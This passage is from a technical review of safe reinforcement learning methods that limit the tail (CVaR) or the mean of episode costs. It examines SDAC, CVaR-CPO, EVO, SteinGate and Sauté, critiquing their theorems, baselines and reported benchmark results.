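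*Trust Region-Based Safe Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Multiple Constraints* (Kim, Lee and Oh, 2023) avoids the ratios by drawing fresh actions from the new policy and evaluating them with the critic. In MuJoCo tests, this worked better than reweighting. The paper's algorithm, SDAC, also replaces TRC's critics with quantile critics. It trains them on a mixture of one-step targets, which carry over the critic's own errors, and targets that follow the stored episode for longer, which are noisy. In a two-state test, the distance between the learned and the true distribution after 25 iterations was 2.8 with one-step targets, 1.1 with the longest targets and 0.9 with a mixture.

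SDAC nevertheless uses these quantiles only to compute a mean and a standard deviation, then applies the same formula as TRC. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the result is not a coherent risk measure. For example, at α = 0.75 the formula gives 12.8 for a policy whose cost is 10 in nine episodes out of ten and zero in the tenth, but only 10 for a policy whose cost is always 10.

SDAC's main novelty is its recovery step for several constraints. The simplest approach, which Kim and colleagues trace to *CRPO*, picks one violated constraint and reduces its violation, which may make another worse. SDAC looks for the smallest step that makes progress on every violated constraint and keeps the others satisfied. It caps the progress required on each constraint at the most that a step within the trust region could make on that constraint alone, so a constraint with large gradients cannot dominate.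 If the resulting step leaves the trust region, SDAC shortens it.

Kim and colleagues prove that this reaches a policy satisfying all the constraints in finitely many updates if the trust region is small enough. The theorem assumes that each constraint is convex in the policy parameters and that some policy satisfies them all with a margin. Convexity fails even in the earlier one-decision example, although they call the assumptions reasonable because work on multi-task learning makes similar ones.

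There, a risky action has a reward of 1 and a cost of 10, and CVaR at α = 0.9 may not exceed 5. If the agent takes the action with probability p, the Gaussian formula gives

10p + 17.55 √(p(1 − p)).

At p = 0.5, where Chow and colleagues' penalty vanished, this formula still has a positive slope, so recovery correctly lowers p, stopping at about 0.066, where the true CVaR is 6.6. Above p = 0.75, the formula's value falls as p rises, because the variance shrinks to zero at p = 1, where the cost is always 10. Recovery that starts in this range therefore raises p until the agent takes the risky action every time.

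The recovery step worked well in practice. Kim and colleagues trained two four-legged robots and the two-legged Cassie to follow speed commands with constraints on body angle, height and foot timing. SDAC had the highest return and the fewest violations on all three robots, and the next-best method took 1.93 times as many steps to satisfy every constraint. These tests limited only mean costs, so they don't show how well SDAC controls tail costs. On four Safety Gym tasks that used the tail formula at α = 0.75, SDAC met the limit every time, and the next-best method had 1.78 times as many violations over training.

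### Trust regions without the Gaussian formula

A trust-region method can instead use the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula. With ν fixed, the constraint is on the mean cost of the augmented process, so CPO's surrogate and its error bound apply directly. The algorithm can reset ν to the VaR of the latest episodes before each update. However, the error bound is looser by a factor of 1/(1 − α), or 20 at α = 0.95, and tail episodes are still scarce.

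In *CVaR-Constrained Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Leng and colleagues (2024) present CVaR-CPO, which formulates the trust-region problem on an augmented state and estimates CVaR-related quantities with a critic that learns the cost distribution. Kim and colleagues had decided against an auxiliary variable because methods that used one were unstable in the TRC experiments. But those methods also used multipliers and estimated the tail from samples, so the auxiliary variable may not have caused the instability.

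More recent work has moved away from CVaR. Gao and colleagues constrain an extreme quantile, and Canary, from September 2026, uses the Cantelli condition. Canary has the soundest surrogate of the methods based on two moments because it does not assume a Gaussian distribution and takes earlier costs into account. On two tasks it did not settle within its own constraint, which suggests that it used many updates for recovery. This may help explain its low returns.

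### Compared with a multiplier

Tangri and Calliess also included CPPO in their tests of Canary, which set a 2% limit on the violation probability. The results for CPPO and CVaR-CPO give the closest comparison between a trust region and a multiplier under a CVaR constraint. The figures again cover the second half of training, and the variation is the standard deviation over that period, in percentage points.

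| Task | CVaR-CPO: violations, variation, return | CPPO: violations, variation, return |
|---|---|---|
| EcoAnt | 3.8%, 1.7, 123 | 4.8%, 2.1, 48 |
| PointGoal | 1.5%, 1.2, 6.4 | 4.5%, 2.2, 7.3 |
| IcyLake | 2.0%, 0.8, 0.93 | 35.4%, 2.7, 1.00 |

CVaR-CPO's violation rate was lower and varied less on every task. On IcyLake, CPPO's violation rate was 30.8%, higher than that of unconstrained PPO, so its constraint was evidently ineffective. But CVaR-CPO also has a better critic, so its advantage cannot be attributed to the trust region alone. A trust region does not guarantee safety during training either. More than 2% of CVaR-CPO's EcoAnt episodes exceeded the threshold, which means it violated its CVaR constraint too.

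The argument about step sizes rests more on how the methods are built than on experiments. CPPO has separate learning rates for the policy, the VaR variable, the multiplier and the critic. A trust-region method still needs a learning rate for its critics, but a single number, δ, controls the policy update. If the designer scales all rewards by ten, CPPO's multiplier has to become ten times as large, which takes longer at the same learning rate, while the trust-region step does not change. But δ has to suit the task, and SDAC's theorem requires a smaller δ when the safety margin is smaller.

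A trust-region update takes more computation than an ordinary gradient step because it involves the inverse of a matrix with one row and column per policy parameter. For TRC's network of about 276,000 parameters, the matrix would have about 76 billion entries. Implementations usually avoid storing it and solve the equations iteratively, which takes several times the work of an ordinary gradient step. The work in SDAC's recovery step also grows with the square of the number of constraints. With three constraints on a four-legged robot, SDAC was the third fastest of four algorithms in total training time.

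## Comparisons with methods that constrain the mean cost

CVaR is never below the mean, so a CVaR limit of 25 is at least as strict as a mean limit of 25. A policy that meets the stricter limit should have fewer high-cost episodes, and an experiment that uses the same limit for both constraints shows little more than that. A more useful experiment would test whether a CVaR constraint does better than a mean constraint with a lower limit.

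### The matched budget

In the earlier example, where the episode cost is Gaussian with a standard deviation of 10, a CVaR limit of 25 at α = 0.9 is equivalent to limiting the mean to about 7.5. A fair comparison therefore gives the mean-cost method a budget of 7.5 rather than 25.

Let m be the mean cost of the best policy under the CVaR limit. A method that limits the mean cost to m can choose the same policy, or perhaps one with a higher return and a worse tail. If both methods optimise perfectly, the mean-constrained method therefore cannot have a lower return. The CVaR constraint can only add a better tail at the same mean cost, which a comparison of return and mean cost alone cannot show. If the CVaR method achieves both a higher return and a lower mean cost, the reason must be better optimisation, such as a better critic or more careful tuning.

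The CVaR method allows a policy that keeps the mean cost at 20 but reduces the standard deviation to 2.8, which also gives a CVaR of 25. A mean-cost limit of 7.5 rules that policy out, however high its return. The value of a tail constraint therefore depends on whether the task allows such policies. If a robot can reduce its highest costs only by staying further from hazards, its mean cost falls too, and the two constraints lead to much the same behaviour.

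The 7.5 figure is only a guide, because the standard deviation usually changes with the mean. If the standard deviation always equals the mean, the matched budget is 9.1. The Gaussian formula can also be far off, as Tangri and Calliess found on EcoAnt. A researcher can avoid both problems by training the mean-cost method at several budgets, measuring each policy's CVaR, and comparing returns at equal CVaR.

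### Which studies come closest

Three papers propose other kinds of methods and use tail-constrained ones as baselines, so the researchers had no reason to favour CVaR. A fourth, *SteinGate* (Chemingui, Fan and colleagues, 2026), compares mean-cost methods with EVO, Gao and colleagues' extreme-value algorithm. None of the four is a neutral benchmark, since each introduces its own method.

| Study | Tasks | Seeds | Budget | α | Mean-cost baselines | Tail baselines | Tail measure |
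|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sootla and colleagues | Reacher, two navigation | 5 | 10 and 20 | 0.99 | CPO, two Lagrangian methods | CVaR-Lagrangian | 90% and 99% quantiles |
| Gao and colleagues | four navigation, four velocity | 6 | 25 | not stated | CPO, PPO-Lagrangian, RCPO | WCSAC | violation rate, only within a combined score |
| Chemingui and colleagues | the same eight | 6 | 25 | none | CPO, RCPO, PCPO, two Lagrangian methods | EVO | share of episodes within budget |
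| Tangri and Calliess | EcoAnt, PointGoal, IcyLake | 30 | 150, 100 and 5.5 | 0.98 | none | CPPO, CVaR-CPO, CPO with indicator | share of episodes over the threshold |

None of these studies tests a mean-cost baseline with a smaller budget. Gao and colleagues and Chemingui and colleagues varied the budget, but only for their own algorithms. Kim and Oh came closer in their trust-region experiments by running CPO with three mean limits and reporting the best result. Yang and colleagues trained the same quantile critic with a mean constraint and with a CVaR constraint, each with a budget of 25. Under the mean constraint on PointGoal1, the tail cost was about 5 above the mean, so a mean budget of about 20 would have been a fair comparison.

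Tangri and Calliess use the most seeds and are the only ones to report standard errors, but they test no mean-cost method, so their results only compare ways of limiting the tail of the cost. CVaR-CPO had fewer violations than CPO with the indicator on PointGoal and more on EcoAnt. Both differences are well beyond the variation between seeds, since the standard errors are at most 0.2 percentage points. The returns of CPPO and CVaR-CPO on PointGoal cannot be distinguished, given standard errors of 1.6 and 2.0.

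### Sauté RL's CVaR baseline

Sauté aims to keep every episode within budget by giving the agent its remaining budget as an extra input and replacing the reward with a fixed penalty once the budget runs out. Sootla and colleagues used several baselines, including a Lagrangian version of TRPO with a CVaR constraint. TRPO is the unconstrained trust-region method that CPO extends.

This baseline, CVaR-Lagrangian, has no VaR variable ν. It averages the worst 1% of episode costs in each batch. The printed formula divides by zero for batches of fewer than 100 episodes, so the code presumably always includes at least the worst episode. Sootla and colleagues write that this average replaces the mean and that the algorithm needs no other change, but they do not explain how an average over whole episodes enters the advantage of a single action. If the worst episodes affect only the multiplier, the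 policy step still lowers the average cost. The baseline would then be close to the fair rival, because it would be a mean-cost method whose effective budget shrinks until the worst episodes meet the constraint.

Each cell gives the return, the mean cost and the 99% quantile of the cost, all measured on training episodes. PID-Lagrangian sets its multiplier with the controller of Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel.

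| Method | Point, budget 20 | Car, budget 20 | Reacher, budget 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO, no constraint | 2.89, 16.2, 55 | 2.96, 19.9, 68 | −60.9, 18.2, 19.4 |
| CPO | 2.93, 17.9, 58 | 2.91, 16.8, 73 | −60.9, 10.0, 13.2 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 2.96, 19.2, 55 | 2.91, 16.7, 64 | −61.2, 6.4, 14.9 |
| PID-Lagrangian | 2.90, 18.2, 60 | 2.91, 13.7, 83 | −61.2, 5.7, 10.9 |
| CVaR-Lagrangian | 2.90, 0.9, 33 | 2.72, 1.0, 39 | −60.9, 7.8, 17.4 |
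| Sauté | 2.77, 0.2, 0 | 2.81, 0.2, 0 | −61.4, 4.5, 9.1 |

On the two navigation tasks, CVaR-Lagrangian's mean cost was about 94% to 95% lower than TRPO-Lagrangian's. The differences in return are too small to be meaningful, given standard deviations of about 0.5. The costs have no reported measure of spread, but a single lucky seed cannot explain the reduction. Costs are never negative, so if the five seeds contribute equally, a mean cost of 0.93 means no seed averaged more than 4.7.

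The comparison is still unfair to the mean-cost methods. Sootla and colleagues set the budget to the average cost of unconstrained TRPO, so a mean constraint barely restricted the policy. The CVaR policy kept nearly all of its return at a mean cost of about 1, and a mean budget at that level would have permitted it too. The hazard is in a fixed place near the goal, and a robot can avoid it with a short detour, so any strict limit might have worked. CVaR-Lagrangian also exceeded its own limit of 20. Its 99% quantiles were 33 and 39, and CVaR at that level cannot be lower than the quantile.

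On Reacher, a robot-arm task, the mean budget was binding, and CVaR-Lagrangian had a worse cost tail than all three mean-cost methods. CPO had a mean cost of 9.95 against a budget of 10, and its 99% quantile was 13, compared with 17 for CVaR-Lagrangian. The two methods had almost equal returns. Sootla and colleagues note that none of the Lagrangian methods converged on this task, and they describe a settings search for TRPO-Lagrangian but not for CVaR-Lagrangian. The result is therefore weak evidence against CVaR constraints in general, but it shows that a well-enforced mean constraint can produce a better tail than a poorly enforced CVaR constraint.

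### Extreme Value Policy Optimization

Because EVO amounts to a mean-cost constraint with a safety margin, it is the nearest thing to the matched rival in these studies.

The margin depends on the mean cost as well as the tail. Gao and colleagues raise the quantile level while the mean cost is above the full budget and lower it while the mean cost is below. A policy that stays within budget for long enough would therefore lose its margin.

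EVO also reuses old episodes to fit the tail, but the method as printed does this incorrectly. It multiplies an old cost by the ratio of an action's new probability to its old one, which gives the right mean but distorts the tail. For example, a ratio of 2 turns an episode that cost 20 into one that cost 40, when it should count as two episodes that cost 20.

Gao and colleagues ran each seed for 10 million steps and show return and average cost mainly as learning curves. They report that EVO stayed within the cost budget with a return comparable to CPO's. CPO exceeded the budget on PointGoal1, and WCSAC exceeded it on CarCircle1 and HalfCheetah. PPO-Lagrangian and RCPO, another Lagrangian method, often exceeded the budget, and PPO-Lagrangian also oscillated. The study has no separate quantile baseline such as QCPO. In an ablation, replacing the fitted tail with a constant quantile constraint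 kept costs within the budget but lowered the return.

Gao and colleagues report performance only as normalised scores. Before normalisation, each score is the average return divided by the share of episodes over budget plus a constant. The normalised scores of the five methods, which include Sauté and its successor Simmer, add up to about 1 on each task.

| Task | CPO | WCSAC | EVO |
|---|---|---|---|
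| CarGoal1 | 0.169 | 0.163 | 0.267 |
| CarCircle1 | 0.147 | 0.156 | 0.237 |
| PointGoal1 | 0.175 | 0.172 | 0.275 |
| PointCircle1 | 0.186 | 0.211 | 0.236 |
| Ant | 0.132 | 0.129 | 0.250 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.166 | 0.146 | 0.233 |
| Humanoid | 0.168 | 0.186 | 0.219 |
| Swimmer | 0.159 | 0.180 | 0.213 |

WCSAC and CPO each score higher on four of the eight tasks. The differences are at most 0.025 and the scores have no error bars, so they give no evidence that either kind of constraint is better. EVO scores higher than both on all eight tasks, which is unlikely to be chance alone, but the size of its lead depends on the constant. If two methods had the same return and exceeded the budget in 0% and 50% of episodes, their scores would differ by a factor of 51 with a constant of 0.01, but only by a factor of 2 with a constant of 0.5. The scores on any one task differ by less than a factor of 2,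 so either the violation rates were similar or the constant was large enough to hide most of the difference.

It is also unclear which version of WCSAC Gao and colleagues ran. They do not state its α, and they list a clip ratio among its settings, although clipping is part of PPO, not SAC.

### SteinGate

SteinGate builds on CPO and decides after each batch whether to raise the reward or lower the cost. It divides each episode's cost by the budget, caps the result at 1, and compares these values with a reference distribution chosen by the designer. This distribution specifies what fraction of episodes should have zero cost, what fraction may exceed the budget, and how the remaining costs should be distributed. SteinGate makes the comparison with the kernelized Stein discrepancy, which measures how far a sample is from a known distribution without estimating the sample's density. If the discrepancy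 is small enough, it updates the policy to raise the reward. Otherwise, it updates the policy to lower the cost.

Because of the cap, 26 unsafe steps count the same as 500, so the method is closer to a chance constraint than to CVaR. Each update in the Goal tasks uses only 16 episodes. An override in the code skips the comparison when the batch has no violations and its average risk is low. At a true violation probability of 5%, about 44% of 16-episode batches contain no violation. Chemingui and colleagues prove a safety bound, but the weight it requires on the mismatch grows without limit as the policy approaches the reference, so the bound cannot cover a policy that matches the reference exactly.

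The table covers the last fifth of training. Each cell gives the share of episodes within the budget of 25 and the average return of those episodes only.

| Task | CPO | EVO | Sauté | Simmer | SteinGate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | 26%, 19.2 | 99%, 3.7 | 56%, 14.3 | 86%, 12.3 | 99%, 9.8 |
| CarGoal1 | 26%, 22.9 | 100%, 3.2 | 58%, 17.5 | 70%, 15.6 | 100%, 12.7 |
| PointCircle1 | 78%, 47.2 | 99%, 44.3 | 99%, 41.3 | 92%, 40.8 | 99%, 46.2 |
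| CarCircle1 | 58%, 18.2 | 100%, 15.6 | 100%, 14.3 | 98%, 14.5 | 100%, 16.8 |

Chemingui and colleagues do not report the spread between seeds, but the averages limit how large it can be. On PointGoal1, SteinGate's average share of 98.7% over six seeds means that every seed reached at least 92%, while CPO's average of 25.8% means that at most one of its seeds did. The same holds on CarGoal1, so the gap on the Goal tasks is real. On the Circle tasks, three or four of CPO's six seeds could have matched SteinGate, and the differences in return are too small to interpret without error bars.

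If EVO stands in for a stricter mean budget, the return lost to that budget varies widely by task. EVO's return was 6% and 14% lower than CPO's on the Circle tasks, but 81% and 86% lower on the Goal tasks. SteinGate kept just as many episodes within budget on the Goal tasks with three to four times EVO's return, so strict safety on those tasks does not require giving up as much return as EVO did.

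However, EVO may have scored poorly because of how it was run. Gao and colleagues report that EVO's return was comparable to CPO's on the same tasks, with the same budget, number of seeds and training length. Chemingui and colleagues found that EVO's released code left nine settings undocumented, and they chose values after a limited search. Because EVO's results differ so much between the two papers, its poor score is weak evidence about the type of constraint it uses.

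The mean-cost baselines are also weak comparisons because they did not reliably enforce the mean limit. CPO and RCPO had average costs close to or above 25, PCPO exceeded the limit at times, and PPO-Lagrangian and TRPO-Lagrangian stayed above it for long periods. These failures do not show what a properly enforced mean limit would hide. Sauté and Simmer, which aim to keep every episode within budget, also fell well short of that aim on the Goal tasks. Chemingui and colleagues write that SteinGate consistently had higher returns than these two, but their own figures show lower returns for SteinGate on both Goal tasks.

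### Noise, tuning and unspent budget

The best argument for constraining the mean is that every episode with a cost helps to estimate it. Tangri and Calliess show that the relative variance of the mean-cost estimate scales as 1/(fN), where f is the share of episodes with any cost and N is the batch size. For CVaR, it scales as 1/((1 − α)N). If costs are Gaussian, estimating CVaR with the same standard error as the mean takes about 3.7 times as many episodes at α = 0.9 and 12 times as many at α = 0.98. The advantage largely disappears when few episodes have any cost. If f is 2%, for example, the mean is about as hard to estimate in relative terms as CVaR at α = 0.98.

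A designer who uses a matched mean budget still needs tail data to check the CVaR of the trained policy. This check happens after training and can use as many episodes as necessary, whereas a CVaR method needs a usable tail estimate at every update. However, finding the right mean budget can take several training runs.

Mean-cost methods also have fewer settings, since they need neither a VaR variable nor a model of the cost distribution. Tangri and Calliess ran CPPO using a PID controller with a gain of 15 on IcyLake, 60 on PointGoal and 600 on EcoAnt. The need for tuning counts only partly against CVaR, because mean-cost Lagrangian methods also have multipliers to tune. Computing time matters less, since EVO took about 4% longer to train than CPO, and fitting the tail took only a few seconds of a nearly 12-hour run.

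A mean constraint also makes fuller use of a budget that applies to the average cost. If the cost is wear on a motor and the owner can accept an average of 25, a policy with a mean of 7.5 gives up return for no benefit.

### Where no mean budget works

These arguments are no longer convincing when the mean cost can be low despite rare or unevenly distributed harm. Sootla and colleagues designed a double-pendulum task in which lowering the safety cost also lowers performance. CPO and TRPO-Lagrangian met the average budget by favouring safety from some starting positions and performance from others. Some of their episodes looked like those of unconstrained TRPO. A smaller mean budget would reduce the number of such episodes but would still let the policy offset high costs from some starting positions with low costs from others.

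In the guarded maze of McCarthy and colleagues, the long route always costs 4, while the short route earns more reward but costs 20 if a guard is present. When the guard appears in 15% of episodes, the short route has a mean cost of 4.7, so an agent that always heads for the goal would have to take the long route to meet a mean budget of 4. SAC-Lagrangian preferred the short route, but its budget was 5, so this result is not evidence against a stricter mean constraint.

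When the guard appears in only 10% of episodes, the short route's mean cost falls to 3.8. Any limit on the mean cost that permits the long route now also permits the short one, which earns more reward. A CVaR limit of 5 at α = 0.95 still rules out the short route, because its worst 5% of episodes all have a cost of 20. Even so, WCSAC usually failed to find the long route.
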